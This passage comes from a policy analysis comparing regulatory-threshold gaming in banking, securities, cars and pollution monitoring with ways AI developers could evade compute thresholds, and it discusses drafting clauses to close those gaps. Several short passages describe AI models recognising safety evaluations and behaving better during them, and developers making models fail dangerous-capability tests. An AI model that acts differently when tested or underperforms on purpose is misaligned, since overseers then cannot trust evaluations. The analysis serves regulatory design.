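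The evidence that the rules caused the bunching is fairly strong. Alvero and colleagues found no effect before 2010, or at $20 billion and $40 billion, where no new rules began. After Congress relaxed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2018, their estimate of the rules' cost fell by about half at $10 billion and almost disappeared at $50 billion.

From 2020, regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with higher ones, including $100 billion and $250 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026) shows that the bunching then faded at $50 billion and appeared just below $100 billion and, less clearly, $250 billion. Even so, five banks grew past $100 billion between 2020 and 2023, compared with four in the previous four years. Pandemic deposits and inflation were making banks larger at the time, so the new thresholds may have slowed some banks' growth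 without stopping it.

These banks did much the same as a developer that trains a smaller model to stay below 10^25 FLOP. In both cases, avoidance is worthwhile only in a narrow range above the threshold, up to about 10% for the banks and about 20% for a developer with compliance costs of €1 million.

Asset and compute thresholds are much less alike in how size is measured. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line*, asset thresholds are objective and transparent, which leaves little opportunity for arbitrage. Banks count assets in dollars under common accounting rules, and auditors check the larger banks' annual accounts. Developers estimate their own FLOP, so a developer near the threshold may lower its estimate without changing the model. No one could have predicted this response from the bank studies. A bank can also shrink after crossing a threshold, but a model's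 training compute can only grow.

### Small companies that put off an audit

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires managers of listed American companies to assess their companies' internal financial controls and an outside auditor to report on that assessment. From 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed these requirements for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by people who don't control the company) below $75 million.

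*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that some companies stayed small to keep the postponement. In a 2008 draft, Gao and colleagues used 6,946 annual observations of companies worth up to $150 million to compare companies below the $75 million threshold with companies that had already crossed it. The threshold mattered little to the second group, because for most of the period a company could return to the lighter rules only after its revenue and float had both been below $25 million for two years.

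They then subtracted the difference between similar groups in 1999 to 2001, before the law existed. By this measure, the law made a company below the threshold 8.5 percentage points more likely to be under $75 million a year later. Across the whole sample, 77% of companies were under that amount a year later.

Companies below the threshold invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. The SEC measured float, the market value of those shares, on the last business day of the second fiscal quarter. In that quarter, the companies released more bad news and reported lower earnings, although managers normally have good reason to keep the share price up. Gao and colleagues could not tell whether managers were saving shareholders the cost of compliance or protecting themselves from closer scrutiny.

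Later data on a much larger set of companies suggests a smaller and shorter-lived response. Bunching below $75 million in float was statistically clear but modest from 2003 to 2009, and virtually absent from 2010 to 2015. This casts doubt on claims that the rules were a heavy burden, though it doesn't settle the matter, because nobody can observe what it costs a company to hold down its float.

The American state AI laws have a similar company-size test, a $500 million revenue threshold. Revenue and float are both measured in dollars, so the evidence applies better to this threshold than to compute thresholds. But a company can't lower a year's revenue by releasing bad news before a single test date. It would have to turn away customers or delay sales until January.

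### Moving loans off the balance sheet

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, international rules generally required at least $80 million of capital for $1 billion of business loans. A bank could reduce this requirement by setting up a conduit, a separate company that held the loans:

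1. The bank sells $1 billion of loans to the conduit.
2. The conduit pays for them by issuing commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, to investors such as money market funds.
3. The bank promises to buy the loans at full price if investors stop renewing the paper, provided the loans are not in default.
4. Regulators treat the promise as a source of emergency cash instead of insurance against losses. From 2004, American rules required only a tenth as much capital for such a promise, or $8 million.

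The condition about default gave the bank little protection. Loans usually lose value well before borrowers stop paying, and much of the paper came due within weeks. Nervous investors could refuse to renew it before the loans defaulted, and the bank then had to buy the loans at full price.

| | Bank keeps the loans | Bank moves the loans to a conduit |
|---|---|---|
| Loans on the bank's balance sheet | $1 billion | None |
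| Source of funding | $920 million from depositors and lenders, $80 million from owners | $1 billion from buyers of commercial paper |
| Capital the bank must hold | $80 million | $8 million |
| Bank's loss if the loans lose $50 million | $50 million | Up to $50 million |
| Required capital left afterwards | $30 million | None, with a shortfall of up to $42 million |

*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) found that commercial banks had put $1.3 trillion of assets into conduits and insured them with explicit guarantees. Banks with less capital used guarantees that lowered their capital requirements more often, which suggests that reducing those requirements was an important motive. Conduits also gave banks access to cheap short-term funding, which may have been another.

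In a 2010 draft, Acharya and colleagues report that when the crisis began, banks with more exposure to conduits had lower stock returns, and that most of the losses stayed with the banks instead of passing to outside investors. The banks had lowered their capital requirements while keeping the risk that the capital was meant to cover.

A developer does something similar when it keeps a large teacher model off the market and sells only the student. The EU's total leaves out most of the compute, much as the capital rules barely counted the loans held in conduits. But a regulator could read the banks' guarantees and see how much risk the banks still carried, whereas no contract records how much of a teacher's ability its student has kept. The banks also bore most of the conduits' losses, which should have made them careful, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people other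 than its developer.

### Borrowing less on reporting day

Banks often borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos. The bank sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. Repos enlarge a bank's balance sheet, which lowers its leverage ratio (roughly its capital divided by its total assets). The international minimum for this ratio is 3%.

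Suppose a bank has $30 billion of capital and $1,050 billion of assets, a capital-to-assets ratio of 2.86%. On the last day of the quarter, it sells $60 billion of securities and uses the cash to repay repos. Its assets fall to $990 billion and its ratio rises to 3.03%. The next morning it can reverse both steps. If its regulator used the average of 90 daily figures instead of the quarter-end figure, the ratio would stay at 2.86%.

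Banks use both methods, so researchers can compare them. According to another post on Liberty Street Economics, banks based in the euro area, Switzerland and Japan reported their ratios as of the last day of the quarter, while American and British banks mostly reported daily averages. Both groups borrow in the same American market, so if a general shortage of cash caused borrowing to fall at the end of each quarter, it should affect both.

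In *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets* (2015), Munyan found that non-American banks with relatively low capital ratios cut their borrowing by an average of $170 billion before each quarter-end and resumed borrowing as soon as the new quarter began. The cut was about 10% of the market he studied, where a third party handles the cash and securities, and more than double the fall in the whole market during the turmoil of 2008. Munyan used confidential regulatory data, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Seasonality in Repo Markets Described in Latest Working Paper* (2015). Apart from reporting rules, few differences between banks from different countries would appear for only a few days every three months.

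*Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, a later European study using daily records of individual transactions, attributes the drop in repos at reporting dates to banks wanting to borrow less rather than investors offering less cash. It also found that banks with below-median leverage ratios cut their repos more than other banks, as one would expect if they were trying to improve the ratios they reported.

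Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008, also used repos to hide up to $50 billion at the end of each quarter (Munyan, 2015, *Short-Term Funding Markets and Systemic Risk*). It recorded the repos as sales, so investors could not see that it would soon have to buy the securities back.

AI developers can't copy banks' quarter-end reductions, because a compute threshold applies to a model's total training to date. Timing matters more in rules with a cut-off date, such as the EU's later deadline for older models or the calendar-year revenue test in the state laws. But a developer can use a cut-off date only once for each model, whereas a bank can repeat its reductions every quarter at little cost.

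### Cash deposits below $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, a rule intended to expose money laundering and tax evasion. Someone with $19,000 in cash could try to avoid a report by depositing $9,500 on each of two days. Congress made this a crime, known as structuring. No bunching study measures how common structuring is, so the case is mainly evidence of how legislators responded to splitting.

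The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies only if a person acts "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement, so a series of deposits below $10,000 is not enough by itself. The lawyer Christopher Combs (2026) explains in *Structuring Transactions to Evade Reporting Requirements* that an unsuccessful attempt is still an offence, and that splitting cash to avoid a report is illegal even if the cash came from a lawful source. The maximum prison sentence is five years, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or moves more than $100,000 in a year as part of a pattern of illegal activity, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*.

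In 1994, the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year, but prosecutors still have to show that the defendant knew about the reporting rule and meant to avoid it.

Enforcement has also harmed people with nothing to hide. A grocer whose insurance covers only $10,000 of cash in the shop has a good reason to make frequent deposits just below that amount. In bank records, these deposits can look the same as structuring. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, seized money from small businesses on this basis, often without charging anyone with a crime, and the owners had to go to court to get it back.

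In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration criticised the IRS for enforcing the law against structuring mainly against people who had obtained their money legally. Since Congress changed the rules in 2019, the IRS can seize money for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or the person split it up to hide another crime, but structuring legally obtained money is still an offence.

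The $10,000 figure dates from the 1970s, and inflation has since brought many more ordinary transactions above it. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering raising bank reporting thresholds and might take into account how long a bank has known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

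Splitting a deposit is most like dividing a training run between companies under common control, each of which stays below the threshold. In both cases, the parts look harmless and only the total matters. But two models trained separately with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each aren't equivalent to one model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, whereas two deposits of $9,500 always total $19,000. The compute adds up only if one company continues training the other's model or somebody merges the models.

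Investigators can also find structuring in bank records, which show the date and amount of every deposit. Nobody keeps a comparable record of who trained which weights and how much compute they used. An AI regulator would have to ask the companies for that information, and companies below the threshold may never have told it about their models.

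## What did manufacturers and polluters do when environmental rules drew lines?

Carmakers have adjusted fuel-economy ratings to avoid a tax, added weight to cars to qualify for easier targets, and prepared cars for laboratory tests in ways that did not benefit drivers. Power companies kept old plants running because new ones faced stricter rules, and the air in parts of the United States was cleaner on days the government measured it. Economists can study these responses closely by comparing official figures with a car's weight, its fuel use on the road or satellite images of the air.

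### Ratings that just escape a tax

Under the US Gas Guzzler Tax, a carmaker owes $1,000 on a new car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and nothing on one rated at 22.5. Over 100,000 miles, the second car uses about 20 gallons less fuel.

Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers manipulated their ratings so that cars just qualified for better treatment. They found the same with the fuel-economy labels that dealers must show to buyers, which round to whole numbers, so 22.5 appears as 23 and 22.4 as 22. No tax depends on this rounding, which suggests that carmakers will respond to a fairly small commercial advantage.

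A carmaker can gain a tenth of a mile per gallon with tyres that roll more easily or a slightly lighter part. But a cluster of ratings alone isn't enough to tell whether the carmaker improved the car or only its test result. Congress had last changed the tax rates in 1990, so the steps had been in place for two decades when Sallee and Slemrod published their study.

An AI developer that trims a planned training run from 1.02 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP is doing much the same. But the trimmed car burns a little less fuel, which is the purpose of the tax, while cutting a training run by 3% does not make a model detectably safer. A carmaker must also get its rating from a standard test, while a developer estimates its own compute.

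### Heavier cars for easier targets

Japan sets easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars. Until recently the targets fell in steps, so a small increase in weight could qualify a car for a much easier target. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2014) studied government data on every new car model sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, about 1,100 to 1,700 versions a year.

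Under the older standard, a car that weighed 1,500 kilograms and travelled 12 kilometres on a litre of petrol fell 1 kilometre per litre short of its target of 13. If the carmaker added 20 kilograms, the target dropped to 10.5 and the car beat it by almost 1.5, although it burned slightly more fuel. Carmakers had to meet the targets on average across their sales, so this surplus could also offset another car's shortfall.

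Ito and Sallee counted almost four times as many models at 1,520 kilograms as they would have expected from the weights on either side. They estimated that the rule led carmakers to make about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. When a new standard moved the steps, the clusters moved with them, which is hard to explain except by the rule.

The estimate of 110 kilograms is probably low, because Ito and Sallee assumed that no car moved up by more than one step. It implies that the rule added only about 11 kilograms to the average model. The average rose by about 150 kilograms between 2001 and 2008, so most of the weight gain had other causes.

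Heavier cars are also more dangerous to pedestrians and to people in other cars. Ito and Sallee estimated that this extra danger costs about $1 billion a year, assuming that the rule affected 10% of the five million new cars sold annually. The figure is rough because they had estimated the share of models affected, not the share of sales.

The new standard made most of the steps about half as wide, with a smaller drop in the target at each one. Bunching then weakened wherever an old step had a close counterpart among the new ones:

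| Older standard: step and drop in target | Models at the step, compared with the number expected | Newer standard: nearest step and drop in target | Models at the step, compared with the number expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,270 kg, 3.0 km per litre | 2.5 times | 1,320 kg, 1.4 km per litre | 1.9 times |
| 1,520 kg, 2.5 km per litre | 3.8 times | 1,540 kg, 1.2 km per litre | 2.7 times |
| 1,770 kg, 1.6 km per litre | 3.5 times | 1,770 kg, 1.1 km per litre | 2.8 times |
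| 2,020 kg, 1.1 km per litre | 8.5 times | 2,000 kg, 0.8 km per litre | 3.1 times |

Smaller steps therefore seem to have helped, but carmakers still responded to them. Four times as many models as expected were clustered at a new step at 1,660 kilograms. The smaller steps may have helped more than the table suggests, because from 2009 the government also subsidized cars that beat their targets, which gave carmakers another reason to add weight.

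Japan's 2030 standards replaced the steps with a continuous line, according to ICCT (2019), a clean transport research organisation. If the line fell as fast as the old steps did on average around 1,500 kilograms, adding 20 kilograms would lower the target by about 0.2 kilometres per litre instead of 2.5. Carmakers would have no reason to stop at a particular weight, but they would still gain a little from each extra kilogram. The line also has a minimum target for the heaviest vehicles, so adding weight beyond that point brings no benefit, according to DieselNet's *Japan*, a guide to the country's standards. The target year is still to come, so it is too early to know how well this works.

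Japan could also have stopped basing its targets on weight altogether. Ito and Sallee's simulations suggest that a single target for all cars would cost more than weight-based targets if each carmaker had to meet it alone. But if carmakers could trade credits, the weight-based targets would cost twice as much as the single target, according to *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018).

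The EU's open-source exemption similarly lets a developer put its model in a category with lighter duties by choosing a particular licence. But publishing a model's weights benefits outsiders, whereas making a car heavier makes it worse for everyone except its occupants. Changing the licence also doesn't exempt a developer from the systemic-risk duties.

### Better in the laboratory than on the road

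In 2012, the EU began to enforce limits on the average carbon emissions of new cars. If carmakers had left their cars unchanged, they would have faced average fines of €1,250 per car. Compliance depended on a laboratory test in which a driver ran the car on rollers at a fixed series of speeds.

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared cars' fuel test results with the fuel drivers used on the road. Their data came from a Dutch fuel-card company and covered more than 250,000 drivers and 66 million fuel-station visits between 2004 and 2015. Cars built before 2007, when the EU announced the limits, used only a little more fuel than their ratings. For 2014 models, the average gap was more than 50%, so a car rated at 5 litres per 100 kilometres used over 7.5. They estimate that about 65% of the improvement in test results since the policy began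 was false.

Most of these drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they had little reason to drive economically. But that was also true before 2007, so it doesn't easily explain why the gap grew. The gap also grew by similar amounts for all carmakers.

Carmakers could improve their test results by taping over the test car's seams, removing its side mirrors and over-inflating its tyres. The rules did not expressly forbid modified test cars, so such tricks were largely lawful. The testing companies had little reason to object, because the carmakers paid them.

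In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised a laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The law prohibits such software, known as a defeat device, because it makes a car pollute less in the test than in normal use. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

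Car buyers may have gained from the lawful tricks. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, the money that carmakers saved kept prices down, and this outweighed the harm to buyers who trusted the ratings. But emissions fell less as a result, and they valued the climate harm from the missing reductions at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014.

In 2017 the EU introduced a longer test with stricter conditions, and since 2021 new cars have had to record their own fuel use. The European Commission reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the new test. That is a large improvement on 50%, although the two figures come from different drivers and tests. Plug-in hybrids emitted 3.5 times their official figure, mainly because the test assumed owners would charge them much more often than they do.

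AI developers can prepare for benchmarks in similar ways. A developer can train a model on problems that resemble a published test, which raises the score more than it improves the model. It could also build a model to recognise safety evaluations and behave better during them, much as Volkswagen built cars that detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. If legal duties depended on dangerous abilities, though, a developer trying to avoid those duties would want its model to score low on tests of those abilities.

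AI models are also harder to check than cars. Regulators can measure a car's fuel use on the road as well as in the laboratory, but no instrument measures how dangerous a model is in use. A model may also learn to recognise tests and behave differently in them without anyone intending it, so a difference between its behaviour in tests and in use is weaker evidence of cheating than Volkswagen's software was.

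### Old power plants and major repairs

Rules that grew out of the Clean Air Act of 1970 required new American power plants to install costly pollution controls but exempted existing ones. A plant lost its exemption if its owner made "major modifications", a phrase that led to decades of disputes.

In 1988, Wisconsin Electric proposed replacing worn steam drums and air heaters in five old units at one plant. The company called this routine maintenance, but the Environmental Protection Agency decided the work would extend the plant's life. The Heritage Foundation uses the case to argue for loosening the rules in *Why the New Source Review Program Needs Reform*. In November 1999, the Justice Department sued seven electric utilities for breaking the same rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality and Electricity* (2000).

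Another dispute concerned how to measure whether a repair had increased pollution. Suppose a plant emits 2 tonnes of sulphur dioxide an hour and runs for 6,000 hours a year. If a repair makes it break down less often, so that it runs for 7,500 hours, its annual emissions rise from 12,000 to 15,000 tonnes while its hourly emissions stay the same. Duke Energy argued that the law required regulators to count a repair as a major modification only if it raised hourly emissions. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2007, which closed part of the loophole, as Rabinowitsh explains in *Bringing New Source Review Back*.

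Bushnell and Wolfram's *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (2012) examines whether owners of coal-fired plants invested less in old plants to protect their exemptions. Their working paper of the same title reports some evidence that the risk of enforcement reduced capital spending, but no discernible effect on how the plants operated. Stricter enforcement may therefore have discouraged some repairs, but there is little sign that it made the old plants dirtier.

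The exemption itself did more damage. Exempt plants could stay in service longer or run more, because replacements had to meet the stricter rules. Bialek (2022) estimates that exempt boilers would have emitted a third less each year if the rules had covered them, and that their extra sulphur dioxide cost society up to $65 billion a year. Potts (2019) reports that almost 50 years after the Act, only about a quarter of American power plants had fully updated their pollution controls.

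Congress had more success when it stopped distinguishing between old and new plants. In 1990 it capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants, including existing ones. Some owners installed equipment to remove sulphur dioxide from their exhaust, and others switched to coal with less sulphur. Emissions had fallen by about a third by 2005, although cheaper rail transport for low-sulphur coal also helped.

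The EU's later deadline gives older AI models a similar advantage over newer ones, but only until August 2027, and AI models become outdated much faster than power plants. Developers can also update an old model without losing the extra time, which avoids the problem Bushnell and Wolfram found.

California's rule on "substantially modified" models is closer to the power-plant rules. A developer could respond by keeping its changes small or, as Wisconsin Electric did, by describing a large change as routine. But writing another transparency report costs far less than fitting pollution controls to a power plant, so developers have much less reason to avoid fixing an old model.

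### Cleaner air on monitored days

American counties must keep fine-particle pollution below a federal limit. In counties that fail, factories face stricter permits and the federal government can withhold highway money. To save money, many monitoring sites measure the air only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the dates before the year begins.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. The air was 1.6% dirtier on unmonitored days. The gap was more than 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. Zou found no gap when pollution had been far below that limit.

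Few other things follow a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the most likely cause. Zou found no gap around sites that measured the air every day. At 490 sites that shut down during the study, the gap disappeared after they closed.

The satellite passes over each site once a day, in the morning, and detects particles at every height, so 1.6% is not an exact measure of what people breathed. A gap that small could hide a breach only in counties very close to the limit. For example, if the air contained 15.2 micrograms on unmonitored days, the monitor would record just under 15.

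Local governments were probably involved, because a county's factories could hardly have coordinated this by themselves. Zou found local governments were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy, but this affected only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-products factories, which often have spare capacity and can more easily change when they run.

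After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days it would have taken readings and changed little on the others. Polluters had therefore been cutting emissions on monitored days, not moving them to other days. This made the air slightly cleaner one day in six but misled regulators about the other five.

In 1997 the EPA required sites to monitor fine particles at least one day in three, with exemptions. At sites monitored one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though these sites are often in more polluted places. Zou still found signs of gaming at some of them. Daily monitoring would prevent it but would raise the annual cost of a site from $21,000 to $41,000, adding about $12 million a year across all the sites on the six-day schedule.

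More frequent monitoring is less useful if the people who run a monitor can switch it off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou studied a monitor in Jersey City that took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas.

Hiring outsiders doesn't always solve this problem either. In China, outside firms run the monitoring stations in cities where they have no obvious ties. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* found that some cities then signed other contracts with the firms assigned to them, and that air pollution dropped around the time they signed.

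An AI developer that faces evaluation only before release could likewise weaken its safeguards afterwards. Outsiders would have a better chance of noticing, because they can test a released model whenever they like, whereas pollution has usually dispersed before anyone can measure it. But they can't test a model that a company uses only internally, and a company can change a model on its own servers without telling anyone. The EU's requirement that developers keep assessing systemic-risk models after release reduces this problem.

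### Where limits reduced pollution

The same air-quality limits also brought cleaner air to people living near some monitors. Zou cites studies that found local governments cleaned up the air around monitors that had recorded a breach. In one of them, Auffhammer, Bento and Lowe found that levels of particles up to 10 micrometres across fell by 11% to 14% at monitors above the annual limit. They found no effect at the average monitor in counties that had failed the standard, so officials seem to have focused on the places that determined whether their county complied.

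Some of the improvement in cars was real too. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 35% of Europe's measured gains in fuel economy also appeared on the road. DieselNet's figures show that average fuel economy in Japan rose from 12.3 kilometres per litre in 1995 to 15.0 in 2004 on the same laboratory test. That was almost the level the government expected carmakers to reach by 2010, although the figures don't show how much of the rise the standards caused.

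Each of these rules limited pollution or fuel use, even if companies could manipulate the measurement, whereas a compute threshold limits neither a model's abilities nor the harm it does.

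## How can a threshold be written so that it is harder to game?

No single measure is both easy to apply and hard to game. Drafters can make a threshold harder to game by combining training compute with the size of the developer, adding together work that companies have split up, and spreading duties across more than one threshold. Each of these changes also burdens some developers whose models pose little risk.

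### What a law can measure

Heim and Koessler accept that tested ability and estimates of risk are better guides to danger than training compute, but both are hard to measure, especially before a model exists. Effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for better training methods, is also hard to measure. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a run of 10^25 FLOP today is equivalent to 6 × 10^25 FLOP with last year's methods. But their plausible range runs from no gain to a fiftyfold gain, so the same run could count as anything from 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

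Training cost is easier to understand than FLOP, but it depends on the price of chips. The training cost DeepSeek reported for V3 assumed $2 per chip-hour and would have doubled to about $11.2 million at $4. A company that owns its chips has no rental bill, so it can argue for a low price.

A threshold based on tested ability would cover a distilled or unusually efficient model that a compute threshold misses. However, a developer could train its model to do badly on the test, or avoid looking for dangerous abilities. In their Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) consider the incentive not to look especially harmful because the public relies on developers to find out what their models can do. Testing is also expensive. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every new model for dangerous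 abilities would ruin many start-ups, and that most of the tests would be on models that nobody had reason to worry about.

Unlike compute, the number of users indicates how many people a failure could affect. But nobody can count users before release, a model that a company keeps internal has no customers, and a developer loses track of users once it publishes the weights. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest using user numbers only to supplement compute.

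| Measure | What it covers | How a developer could game it | Cost to honest firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large training runs | Leave items out, distil, or divide the work | Low, since most already track their chips |
| Training cost | Expensive training runs | Assume a low price for its own chips | Low |
| Tested ability | Capable models, however trained | Make the model fail the test, or avoid testing | High if every model needs tests |
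| Number of users | Widely used models | Split one service into several | Low, but includes popular, harmless models |
| Size of the developer | Everything a large company does | Move revenue or spending to other companies | None for small firms, higher for large firms with modest models |

### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make duties depend on the company. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Including planned spending avoids the delay created by the American state laws, under which a company becomes a large developer only in the year after its revenue passes $500 million.

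Part of their argument is that compute will become harder to define. Suppose a company uses a very large model to discover a better architecture, then uses that architecture to train a new model below the threshold. Under a compute threshold, legislators would have to decide whether the first model's compute counts towards the second's, and whether it matters if human researchers contributed half the idea. A law based on spending avoids these questions, and legislators can follow changes in companies' budgets more easily than changes in training methods.

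Some risks also have little to do with any one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or run dozens of small models together as a system more capable than any of them. A law that covers the whole company can address both. It can also require regular reports on any new abilities the company has found, whether or not an update counts as a new model. That would remove most of the uncertainty over "substantially modified" models in California and New York.

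A developer could try to divide its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this tactic in other fields. For example, banking regulators look at who controls a company, and labour law has a test for treating nominally separate firms as one enterprise. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect attempts at evasion to be obvious because so few companies develop frontier AI.

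The more serious objection is that capable small firms would not be covered. A company that spends $900 million a year on research and development falls outside the sample clause, but it could afford a 10^26 FLOP run, which costs between $100 million and €500 million on the estimates used earlier. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they have no good way to regulate those models. They recommend preparing society to withstand attacks, and argue that the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

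A spending threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it, but a developer that cuts its research budget to do so gives up future products as well as one model. The threshold therefore works best on developers that are too far above it to plausibly shrink below it, and worst on efficient newcomers.

### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that lies between compute and tested ability. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If q is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

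loss = average of −ln q, and perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to pre-train, even if the FLOP count stays the same.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. It proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. These limits are meant to slow development rather than decide who has legal duties, but a legislator could also use perplexity to set a legal threshold.

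Companies would first have to agree on the unit for measuring loss. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one developer splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their average losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63, and a limit that applies below 0.7 would stop only the second. Dividing total loss by the number of characters in the passage would remove this difference.

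Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss figures and an offer to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses what that later stage adds. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's objections in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), a limit would give developers a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Lorica adds the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability.

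Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among open-weights reasoning models with the same perplexity before later training, ability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Such a limit could therefore at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to closed models, or if developers had put all their effort into the stages that the limit didn't cover.

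A developer could also game perplexity. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would understate its capability. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good as one of several measures, and that it is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

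Anthropic and OpenAI compete, but Pachocki had already acknowledged two of these problems: companies are hard to compare, and some progress happens outside pre-training. Perplexity looks weaker than compute as a legal trigger because a developer can worsen a model's predictions on the test text without making it much less useful, but cannot reduce the compute it has already used. Perplexity would be more useful to a regulator as a warning that a model with a low compute total is unusually strong.

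### Four clauses for divided and hidden compute

If a law keeps a compute threshold, its drafters can close some of the gaps in how compute is counted. One useful principle is that a definition should still work when companies relabel what they do. Westover and Sheffield (2026) apply this principle in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* to a related problem, limiting the compute that companies spend on making AI more capable. Their definition therefore errs toward including harmless activity rather than leaving out activity that matters, and it excludes anything that uses little compute.

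The first clause deals with unreleased teachers:

*A student's total includes the training compute of any teacher that the same developer trained, unless the developer already meets the systemic-risk duties for that teacher.*

In the earlier distillation example, counting the teacher's compute raises the student's total from 8.7 × 10^24 to 5.87 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then accept the duties for either the teacher or the student, so somebody assesses at least one of them. The teacher's total should include any compute counted from its own teacher. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the duties by distilling twice, as New York's original bill would have allowed.

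Without an exception, the clause would also cover very weak models. Suppose the developer distils the same teacher into a phone model with 1 billion parameters, using 1 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP and running the teacher takes 4 × 10^23, but counting the teacher's training compute would raise the total above 5 × 10^25. The law could exempt students whose total without the teacher's training is below 10^24 FLOP, which would exclude the phone model but still cover the larger student. The clause should also apply only to teachers that supply answers, probabilities or grades for the student to learn from. Otherwise it would cover any model whose developer had used a large internal model to remove spam from its data.

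A second clause would stop a company from dividing the work among its subsidiaries:

*Companies under common control, and companies carrying out a shared plan to train a model, count as one developer.*

In the earlier example, company A trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and company B added 2.9 × 10^24. If both belong to the same parent, the total of 1.19 × 10^25 now counts as one developer's work. In California, two subsidiaries that each used 9 × 10^25 operations on the same model would together count as a frontier developer. This clause also supports the first, because a group could otherwise put the teacher model in one subsidiary and the student in another. It should not add up the compute for models that the companies trained separately.

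The rule would also cover some companies that had planned nothing together. For example, an investment group might own most of both A and B, and B might have downloaded A's public weights, as anyone could. The part of the rule about shared plans could also cover a university that contributed a small experiment to a company's model. A regulator could let companies show that they had worked independently, but the companies would have to pay lawyers to do so.

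If A and B really are independent, a third clause is needed:

*A modifier counts its own compute plus all the compute already spent on the model, including by earlier modifiers. If the total exceeds the threshold, the modifier has the duties, unless its own work used less than 5% of the threshold.*

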